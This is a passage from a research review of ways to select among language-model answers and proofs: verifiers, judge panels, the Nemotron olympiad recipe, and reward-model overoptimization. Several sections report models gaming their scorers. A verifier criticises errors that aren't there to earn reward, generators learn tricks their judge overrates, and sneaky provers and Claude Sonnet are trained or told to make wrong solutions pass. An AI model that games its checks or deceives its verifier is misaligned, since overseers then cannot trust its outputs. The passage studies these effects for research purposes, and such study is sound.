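One alternative to voting and reward models has the generator write each attempt in six labelled parts, including the graph, the proposed set and the final answer. A program checks each part against the rules of causal inference, and the system returns the attempt that passes the most checks, or the earliest of these if there is a tie. On 1,111 pools of attempts, this method chose correctly 42.1% of the time. A reward model chose correctly 30.5% of the time, voting and the generator's confidence were within half a point of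 that, and a model judge did slightly worse. A 72-billion-parameter judge that could see the same graph only matched voting. A version of the program that checked the format but not the causal reasoning scored 23.5%.

On this benchmark, the program and the final marking apply the same rule, so the program's lead is less surprising than it looks. The failure of the other selectors is more informative, because none of them reliably detected a property that a short computation can establish. The team also ran tests in which the program's check differed from the final marking. In one, the generator had to work out the graph from a story. The program checked each attempt against the graph that attempt had produced, while the marking used the true graph. The program still beat voting, by 50.9% to 33.3%.

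Using such a program to answer the question directly can work better than using it to select among candidates. In a separate experiment, the researchers extracted a single graph from the text and had an exact solver answer the question. This scored between 92% and 97% when the text described the graph explicitly, compared with 82% to 84% for checking candidates. The two methods did about equally well when the text was a story with distracting details.

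Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested a verifier that can help when a generator's most common answer is wrong. An ordinary reasoning model writes its reasoning and then gives an answer. Korman trained a second model to work backwards, producing the reasoning from the problem and the answer. It scores a candidate by how probable the candidate's reasoning is, given its answer, averaged over the length of the text. Korman also trained it to rate reasoning that led to correct answers above reasoning that led to wrong ones.

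The experiments used a very small generator, Qwen3-0.6B, with 32 attempts per problem. They included only pools with both correct and wrong candidates. The tasks were Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Generator's confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
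| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |

On Countdown, the inverse model had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for the vote. Most of the gain came from the 1,387 problems where fewer than half the candidates were correct. On those problems, the inverse model chose correctly 92.9% of the time and the vote 38.8%. Accepting the first candidate that the inverse model scored above a set threshold was more accurate than the full 32-sample vote and took only about two samples on average.

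Countdown is a favorable test for the method, though. Anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic, so a few lines of code could select correct answers perfectly. The answer is also a whole expression, which reveals much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. Even picking the shortest reasoning worked well on Countdown, because long attempts are often fruitless searches.

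On GSM8K, the overall difference between the inverse model and the vote is within the noise, but there are larger differences in opposite directions within two groups of problems. Where correct candidates were in the minority, the inverse model was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the vote, a gain of about 27 problems. Where correct candidates were in the majority, it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the vote, a loss of about 23 problems. Someone choosing an answer to an unsolved problem would not know which group the problem belonged to.

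### Checking oneself and checking others

The simplest choice of model to check answers is the one that generated them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tests this choice across 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine problem sets ranging from sudoku and logic to science questions. Its main comparisons use 21 of these models as verifiers, each judging its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

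A verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but improves nothing. The study therefore measures *verifier gain*, the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. Rejection sampling approaches this gain as the number of allowed draws increases. The researchers tested the measure by running rejection sampling with 144 pairs of models. Predicted and actual gains matched more closely with a limit of ten draws than with three.

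Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Being better at solving problems did not help a model improve its own answers. Stronger solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

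One explanation is that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a separate check may repeat work already done. The researchers searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Part of the pattern may also come from the comparison itself, because a strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while the other families it checks include weaker models. Still, Jin and colleagues measured a bias in models checking their own errors, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

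Verification helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual ones. This may be because a derivation can be checked mostly by following its steps, whereas checking a fact requires already knowing it.

### When guided search falls behind

*Beam search* uses a verifier to choose among unfinished solutions. It writes several, keeps those the verifier scores highest, extends each in several ways, and repeats until the solutions are complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* measures how much worse this search can perform than plain sampling. It tests verifiers that estimate either the chance of reaching the right answer or whether each step is correct.

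On GSM8K, search guided by the step-checking verifier had over 20 points more coverage than plain sampling when each method produced one finished solution per problem. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about five points lower. On the harder MATH problems, search guided by the other verifier was already behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The search did more work than plain sampling in these comparisons, because it wrote eight partial solutions at each step for every one it kept.

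Search fell furthest behind on the hardest problems, where guidance should have been most valuable. For one generator, with 32 solutions, search trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When the researchers left the hardest problems out of training, the deficit on those problems grew to 33 points.

To find out why searches failed, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the generator had produced viable partial solutions at every step, but the verifier had discarded all of them at some step. Plain sampling discards nothing early, so a verifier's mistakes can't reduce its coverage. But the experiment measured only coverage, and plain sampling's lead might shrink if it also had to select a single answer. The two generators, Mistral 7B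 and DeepSeekMath 7B, are old and small by current standards.

### Checking the claims that matter

Sometimes no available judge can reliably assess a whole answer, but parts of it are easy to check. A description of a medical scan, for example, may name the type of scan, the organ and an abnormality. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, propose using a limited checking budget on the parts that could change which candidate is chosen.

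The system lists the claims made across the pool and records which candidates assert or deny each one. Checking one claim can raise some candidates and lower others. Checking a claim that all the leading candidates agree on doesn't help choose between them, because the result would raise or lower them together. Before each check, the system estimates how much the possible results would improve its final choice, divides that by the effort required, and picks the check with the highest ratio. It stops when no remaining check seems worth the effort.

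In an ideal case, 64 candidates represent every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions. Six checks, one for each question, then identify the correct candidate with certainty, while checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to reach a 95% chance of finding it.

Real pools of candidates are less orderly. The researchers tested the system on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question. A larger model of the same family did the checks. The system beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, but on two of the four sets the margin was too small to rule out chance. It clearly beat checking randomly chosen claims on only one set, where the random checks did worse than voting. These results are weak evidence for the system's method of choosing checks.

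Weak checks were partly responsible for limiting the gains. On a scale where 0.5 means that a check can't tell good candidates from bad, the larger model's judgements of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, while its judgements of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. Checking single claims was supposed to be more dependable, but it gave less information about which answer to choose. The gains were also limited because some pools contained no correct candidate. This was true in 706 of the 1,333 cases where voting failed on the set with the hardest questions.

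### Using criticism to write a new candidate

A judge's output often includes what is wrong with a rejected solution, but most selectors discard this feedback after ranking the candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa use it to write new candidates. Their system scores the pool against a list of requirements, such as whether a program meets its specification, and picks a winner. If every score is low, or too many requirements remain undecided, the generator writes repaired versions of the winner and runner-up, plus a solution that takes a new approach. It investigates the judge's criticisms rather than assuming they are correct. The system discards duplicates and programs that fail the public tests, then chooses among the original winner and whatever remains.

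The researchers compared the new system, which generates new candidates, with a selector that only ranks the original pool. They tested both with two models on eight benchmarks. The new system was more accurate in nine of the 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance. The two systems also score candidates differently, so the new candidates may not account for all of the gap in accuracy.

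The LiveCodeBench results isolate the effect of the new candidates better. Gemma 4 31B had 117 problems on which all five original programs were wrong, and the system solved 18 of them. Qwen3-32B had 215 such problems, and the system solved 7. All of these solutions came from new candidates, though a few more ordinary attempts, which neither of the study's baselines made, might also have solved some of the problems. The system also failed on some problems for which an original program was correct. Gemma had 18 of these failures, which offset its 18 new solutions, so the system finished with 938 correct programs, the same number that a perfect selector would have found in the original pools.

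## Experiments on selecting written proofs

Written proofs are harder to select than answers or programs. Candidate proofs of the same statement all reach the same conclusion, so the selector can't take a vote on final answers. It has to judge the argument itself, and a single false line can be easy to miss in several pages of sound, well-written mathematics.

Models that are good at finding answers aren't necessarily good at judging proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only to reach correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that a much weaker model had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every proof contained a critical error, so although GPT-5's verdicts were right 85% of the time, all seven proofs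 it accepted were wrong. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking the majority of five judgements helped.

### The Nemotron olympiad recipe

Systems that select proofs therefore rely on many judgements per proof, usually combined with rounds of rewriting. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in full. Nvidia entered it in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The system uses three versions of one large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public release and two that the team trained further on proofs, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples (SFT) and the other by reinforcement learning (RL). It has no proof checker, other tools or internet access.

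It begins by generating 384 candidate proofs for each problem. Each version of the model writes 16 attempts from each of eight prompts, which call for different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples to its own argument.

The SFT and RL versions then each judge every proof eight times without seeing a reference solution. Each judgement consists of a written critique and a score: 1 for a complete and correct proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.

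If it accepts none, it refines up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs. It attaches up to eight critiques to each and has every version of the model write four improved proofs from each. This produces up to 192 new proofs, which go through the same judging and join the old ones in the pool. The cycle can run for eight rounds.

Once a version of the model has written an accepted proof, the system stops drawing proofs from that version. The other versions continue until the end of the round, when the search ends. This leaves up to three finalists, one from each version. If no proof passes in any round, the highest-ranked proof in the pool is the only finalist.

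All three versions now score each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7. The system averages each finalist's 48 scores and submits the proof with the highest average, choosing the shorter proof if there is a tie.

The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. It found all six submitted proofs within about 1,460 GPU-hours, and the complete run used about 4,800.

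### Why the search and the final choice use different prompts

The judge's response to the search prompt determines when the search stops and what the generator should fix, so the prompt asks the judge to go through the key or doubtful steps one by one and explain the effect of each error. The prompt also requires any proof that relies on a published result to prove that result.

Accepted proofs all have perfect scores from the search, so a final prompt is used only to rank the finalists. It is modeled on olympiad marking. The judge first works out, from the problem alone, which milestones a solution must reach, and divides seven points among them, with at least four for the main idea and the critical steps. It then gives points for the milestones the proof establishes. The judge must ignore polish and any claims in the proof about its own correctness, and must state exactly what fails before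 counting something as a gap. Unlike the search prompt, this prompt allows a proof to cite an established, named theorem if the proof checks the theorem's conditions.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that scoring proofs from 0 to 7 had no consistent advantage over a right-or-wrong verdict for picking out a correct proof, but was better for picking the best of the incorrect ones. That matters in an olympiad, where partial solutions earn points. The Nemotron team's main experiments vary the model versions, the judging panel and the mix of generators, so they don't show how much the 48 final scores help.

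### How strict the panel is

Moshkov and colleagues audited the search panel on 300 proofs from a trial run on 30 problems. To determine which proofs were actually correct, they used a jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8), which counted a proof as correct only if it earned all seven points. About two fifths of the proofs met this standard. The precision figures below follow from that share and the two acceptance rates.

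| Panel | Full scores required | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 8 of 8 | 77% | 31.6% | 63% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 36% | 12.4% | 67% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 31% | 4.5% | 83% |
| RL and SFT (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 19% | 1.1% | 92% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 41% | 17.0% | 62% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 69% | 25.4% | 65% |

The panel used at the IMO rejected four out of five correct proofs. The team tolerated this because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search on that problem, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool, usually with a high score, and can still be refined or submitted. Requiring only 14 full scores would have recovered about 27 correct proofs but also accepted about 28 wrong ones.

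The two judges were useful together because they missed different errors. Used alone, the SFT version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the RL version rejected six of them. If the two judges' errors had been independent, the RL version would have rejected about seven. The public release rejected only two of the eight, compared with the five or six expected if its errors had been independent of the SFT version's. These counts are small, but they suggest that two versions of one model can check each other if their training differs in the right way.

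The panel still accepted two proofs that the jury did not mark as fully correct. One lost a single point for a formality. The other scored zero, because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions of the model had given that proof full marks eight times out of eight, so the panel would have accepted it even with the public release added.

The true false-positive rate may be higher than 1.1%, because a jury of models can miss the same errors as the panel. Something similar happened at the IMO, where the system and the jury each gave the proofs a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The difference came entirely from the two problems on which the system earned one point each. The 300 proofs also include an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring ones, so the rates are useful for comparing panels but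 don't describe the full pool.

In one experiment, judging proofs fewer times early in the search would have lost correct ones. A quick filter judged each first-round proof three times instead of 64 and kept the best 32. The researchers traced proofs that the standard system had accepted in later rounds back to the first-round attempts they developed from. On 44% of the problems, the filter would have discarded the original attempt. Human experts read the 14 accepted proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The fourteenth answered a problem whose statement was missing assumptions.

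### Other designs

Other systems use the same basic operations but differ in how they narrow the pool, when they stop and how they make the final choice.

| System | Proofs at the start | When the search stops | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron recipe | 384 | One proof gets full marks from all 16 judgements | Highest mean of 48 scores |
| Knockout and judge | 256 in its proof test | No rewriting | Knockout to 16 proofs, then highest mean of 32 judgements |
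| MaxProof | 32 | Two proofs each pass all four checks | Pairwise knockout, three votes per match |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 64 | One proof passes all 64 checks | Highest average score |

Mahdavi and colleagues combined a knockout with a judge to save computation. Judging each of 256 proofs 32 times takes 8,192 calls to the model, and comparing every pair takes 32,640. Their method runs a GenSelect knockout between pairs of proofs until 16 remain, then judges each of those 32 times, for about 750 calls in all.

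Neither judging nor full pairwise tournaments was clearly better on its own. In tests with two models and two sets of proofs, the better method changed with the model and the set. One set had only 29 problems, and just 14 of them had a correct proof among the candidates, so a single problem moved the result by more than three percentage points. On contest problems with numerical answers, the combined method matched or beat knockouts alone. The evidence that it helps with proofs is thin. On one olympiad problem, it returned a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did.

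MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a search framework built around the company's M3 model, keeps searching until at least two proofs have passed all four of their checks, or for at most ten rounds. It requires two because any single proof with a perfect score might be a false positive. Each round picks four varied proofs and rewrites each in two ways, one repairing the existing argument and the other starting in a new direction. After the search, the proofs with perfect scores compete in a knockout tournament, where the proof with the most votes out of three wins each match. *MaxProof* compares these proofs directly because their scores no longer distinguish them.

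MiniMax was equally cautious when it trained the model, scoring each proof with three verifier set-ups and using the lowest score. In an earlier round of training with a single judge, the share of solutions that the judge rated highly but an independent scorer rated poorly had risen from 2.9% to 8.0%. The company concluded that a verifier used in training should above all accept few wrong proofs, even if it rejects more correct ones and has lower average accuracy. It reports that the complete system passed the gold-medal threshold on the IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026 problems, but these results don't separate the effect of the selector from that of a stronger generator.

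DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a check on critiques of proofs. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to match the scores that mathematicians had given to a sample of proofs. However, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while criticising errors that weren't there. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to decide whether each reported error exists and whether the errors justify the score. During further training, the verifier's reward depended on both the meta-verifier's rating and how closely the verifier's score matched the mathematicians' score.

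The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The size of the gain is uncertain because the verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured it. Better critiques still help a generator that has to act on them, but this check can't detect errors that the verifier overlooks. Moshkov and colleagues used a similar check to prepare training data, and their prompt counts a critique that reports no errors as reasonable even when the proof is obviously wrong.

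DeepSeekMath-V2 uses one model to write proofs and check each one 64 times, on the principle that a proof is more likely to be valid if repeated checks find no errors. Mathematicians graded its highest-scoring proofs from three competitions. It fully solved 20 of 24 problems, including five of six from IMO 2025, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs of the other problems. However, the 64 checks are not independent because the same model makes them all, so they can all miss the same error, as every Nemotron version did when it accepted the same wrong proof.

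Aletheia, a research agent powered by Google's Gemini Deep Think, runs three subagents in a loop. A generator proposes a proof, a verifier checks it and a reviser rewrites it. The Nemotron system has the same three roles, but the model versions that write the first proofs also revise them. Aletheia was designed for research mathematics, including open problems, where no official marking scheme exists.

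### How researchers test proof verifiers

Testing a proof selector requires many proofs of the same problem, all graded by people. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built such a set using 18 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. Six models wrote 864 candidate proofs, 48 for each problem. Two undergraduates labelled each proof as correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. To score a verifier, the researchers drew random groups of k proofs of one problem, had the verifier choose one proof from each group, and recorded how often the chosen proof was correct. Their eight-billion-parameter verifier chose better than the model it was trained from and about as well as several commercial models.

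The labelling took about 90 hours in total, or roughly three minutes per reading. That is fast for an olympiad proof, so some labels are probably wrong. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard, and proofs that were very short or plainly broken, so the set can't show how a verifier performs when correct proofs are very rare.

Other tests measure how often a verifier agrees with human graders on single proofs. Yang and colleagues used 238 of their own proofs and two collections from other groups, the Open Proof Corpus (OPC) and ProofBench.

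| Verifier | Own test set | OPC | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before training | 71.6% | 70.8% | 59.3% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| 32B model before training | 72.5% | 70.2% | 56.9% |
| ProofVerifier-32B | 82.4% | 81.3% | 69.4% |

A verifier can have a respectable agreement rate and still be bad at selecting proofs. The researchers sorted the wrong proofs in their own set by type of error, and their figures imply that ProofVerifier-8B accepted about 43% of them. To reach 76.8% agreement overall, it must have accepted about 90% of the correct ones. Its acceptance therefore roughly doubles the odds that a proof is correct. If one proof in 100 were correct, only about 2% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. On the harder proofs of the Nemotron audit, acceptance by the panel of two judges multiplied the odds by about 17, although the panel accepted far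 fewer correct proofs.

Models produced the training labels for ProofVerifier, and the researchers compared their unanimous judgements with human ones. Three commercial and open models made five judgements of each proof, and the team kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, grouped by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proofs and the method it used. In the worst batch, they agreed with the unanimous verdict only half the time. The team discarded the 12 batches with low agreement and kept the other 18, in which agreement averaged 94.3%. That average is high partly because of this selection.

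The style of a proof also affects how accurately a verifier judges it. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in the style of an online forum, a textbook and a research article, while keeping the logical structure. ProofVerifier-8B agreed with the original labels on 76.8% of the original proofs, but on only 58.2% of the forum versions, 68.5% of the textbook versions and 67.5% of the research versions. It stayed ahead of the untrained model in every style, which the researchers describe as robustness, but its lead shrank from 5.2 points on the originals to between 1.5 and 3.3 on the rewrites.

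Some of the drop may be due to the rewriting. Forum proofs leave out steps that an experienced reader can fill in, so a complete proof may become incomplete when rewritten in that style. Even so, a selector that compares proofs from several generators will have to handle several styles, and may favour one for reasons unrelated to correctness. MiniMax tried to prevent this in training by converting every proof to a standard format before passing it to the verifiers.

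### When a verifier learns the dataset

A verifier can score well on a collection of proofs without checking them. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on OPC with the two classifiers described earlier, the rule about triangles and hyphens and the tiny neural network. The network reached 75% accuracy and the human labels are an estimated 90% accurate, which leaves only about 15 points for measuring skill at checking proofs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B already scored 88%, near the top of that range.

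OPC-R1-8B is a verifier trained from the same starting model as ProofVerifier-8B, using about 3,000 human-labelled OPC proofs. Yang and colleagues found that it scored 82.0% on OPC, about 11 points above the starting model, but 64.6% on their own test set, seven points below the starting model. Differences in how the two groups of graders judged small gaps could explain part of this contrast. But if training had improved its ability to check proofs in general, its score on the second set should not have fallen.

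Mahdavi and colleagues propose testing verifiers on problems with final answers as well as on proofs. They took 19 hard competition problems with integer answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers for each, so a verifier that judged only by the topic or by which model wrote the solution would do no better than chance. They then measured precision, counting a solution as correct if its answer was right. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, however well written it is, so a verifier that accepts it has missed that error.

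The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on OPC's labels, and its precision on a separate set of competition proofs rose from 23% to 54%. On the final-answer problems in the second test, its precision went from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. The model also became much stricter, accepting 17% of the solutions with right answers instead of 67%. The second test led the researchers to suspect that the model had learned to reject proofs with visible faults of presentation, such as missing justifications, without getting better at following the mathematics.

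A final-answer test can't show whether a solution reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so a verifier may have been right to reject some solutions with correct answers. The test also can't cover problems that ask only for a proof. It is most useful as a warning that a verifier may have learned to judge style instead of correctness. This is a possibility if the verifier improves on proofs but not on final answers, and is less likely if it improves on both.

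### From competition proofs to research proofs

Competition problems suit these experiments because people know their solutions and can agree on marks. New problems appear every year, so researchers can test a system on problems that were not in its training data. The IMO result is good evidence because official graders marked proofs of new problems. It shows that a selector made only of language models can pick out correct proofs of hard problems without a reference solution.

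Every competition problem has a solution, usually a short one that uses well-known methods. An open problem may have no proof that the generator can find, and the statement may be false. If a system keeps searching on such a problem until its verifier accepts a proof, and the verifier sometimes accepts wrong ones, the system will eventually return a wrong proof. Olympiad results can't show how often this would happen.

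Research proofs also tend to be longer and to rely more on published work. Mahdavi and colleagues removed all proofs above about 10,000 tokens from their data, noting that these were all incorrect, so their results provide little evidence about long correct proofs. A judge following the Nemotron search prompt would reject a paper that cites a theorem without proving it. Nemotron's final prompt allows such citations, but a judge without internet access must recall the theorem's statement from memory.

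Competitions also reward a system for submitting its best guess. In the trial run on 30 problems, the Nemotron system found no acceptable proof for five. Submitting its highest-ranked proof for each of those five anyway raised its total from 167 to 188 points out of a possible 210. Outside a contest, a mathematician would have to read a rejected proof that might be worth only a few marks, and finding the fault in it could take much longer than three minutes.

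## What happens when candidates are optimised against the selector

A candidate can get the highest score in a pool because it is good or because the selector overrates it. In a large pool, the winner usually scores highest for both reasons, since each extra candidate is another chance for the selector to make a large error in a candidate's favour.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

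Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of a candidate's score is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.8, which is much better than the average of 0 for a random pick but worse than the 2.5 for a perfect selector.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. The share of the score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the standard deviation of the errors were three times that of quality, that share would be a tenth, and the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would have a score of about 7.9 and a quality of about 0.8.

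Choosing from more candidates still improves the result in this model. With 10,000 candidates and the original errors, the top-scoring candidate has an average score of 5.4 and an average quality of 2.7, so it is both better and more overrated than before. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the average overstatement grows no faster than the square root of log N, where N is the number of candidates.

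### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if huge errors are more common. Suppose quality is still standard normal, but one candidate in 100 has an error above 10, one in 10,000 has an error above 100, and so on. The winner of 100 now has an average quality of only about 0.3, and the winner of 10,000 about 0.03. The top score among 10,000 will probably exceed 100, far more than quality could contribute, so almost all of it is the selector's error.

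Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for systems that accept any candidate above a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the average quality of accepted candidates approaches the average for all candidates. The proof requires quality to have a finite average and to be independent of the error. The error must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two errors add up to a very large number, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The quality distribution must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error distribution. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

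Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. They also think error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

A selector that scores candidates from 0 to 1 has bounded errors, but if wrong candidates can reach the maximum score, its precision is still limited, as with a pass/fail verifier.

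### How much selection is too much

Researchers measure selection pressure by how far the candidates a system returns differ from those its generator would produce unaided. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

using natural logarithms. This gives 3.6 for N = 100, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound. The true value is lower if the generator often repeats itself, because choosing among identical candidates changes nothing.

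Gao and colleagues used this measure in 2022 to study how true reward changes as selection gets harder. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and used them to choose among answers from a GPT-3 model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward of the chosen answers, relative to a random pick, followed

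R = d(α − βd).

True reward rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Past d = α/β, the chosen answers are worse than random ones. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward stayed higher under strong selection.

Independent normal errors can't cause this fall in quality, because with such errors quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

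Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a related formula, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also describes training methods with no separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows.

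The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

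### Training the generator on the score

Best-of-N can return only what the generator already produces. If the generator writes a given candidate with probability ε, that candidate appears in a pool of N with probability at most Nε. A false proof that the verifier would accept, but that the generator writes only once in a billion attempts, would appear in a pool of 100 about once in ten million runs.

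Training the generator on the selector's score removes this protection. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes candidates, the selector scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The next candidates come from the updated generator, so small changes compound. If each update doubled the probability of a one-in-a-billion trick, the trick would dominate the output after about 30 updates. The generator doesn't have to start with the whole trick, since a partial version that raises the score slightly can be enough to steer training towards it. MiniMax saw a similar effect when it trained on proofs with a single judge. The share of solutions that the judge overrated nearly tripled.

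KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that, by this measure, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original generator than best-of-N did for the same change in true reward. When they compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

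Systems that rewrite proofs in response to critiques, such as the Nemotron recipe, are an intermediate case because the generator stays the same but each new candidate depends on the selector's earlier output. Afrin and Shihab's bounds extend to this kind of search only if the selector's errors are as well behaved on later candidates as on earlier ones. Rewriting a proof until the critic finds no more errors could easily violate that condition.

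### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a model to fool the verifier, then uses the verifier's mistakes to improve it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted solutions that a weaker verifier could check reliably, accepting correct ones and rejecting any wrong one a similar model might write.

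Each round of the game went as follows:

1. A small verifier, starting afresh, learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover (the generator) and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A much larger prover received new problems, each with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
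4. The new solutions joined the verifier's training examples for the next round.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Separately trained provers also attacked the verifiers. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fourth round of retraining. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of its size succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, and those ten thousand times smaller made the training unstable.

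The team then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a prover had trained only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, until they were as easy as the untrained model's and more often correct. The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

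This legibility came with some loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. They tried to avoid this loss by training one model, the solver, to find answers and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers, even wrong ones. Their system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the original game scored 22.3%. That version may have scored badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, and their models, including Llama 2, are old and small.

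*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested newer models without training them against each other. For each hard multiple-choice science question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answer and told to argue for a wrong one. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to 12 rounds and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that Haiku was a smaller model, the number rose to 18, but the difference could be chance. A model trained to fool Haiku might succeed much more often.

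### Automated alignment researchers

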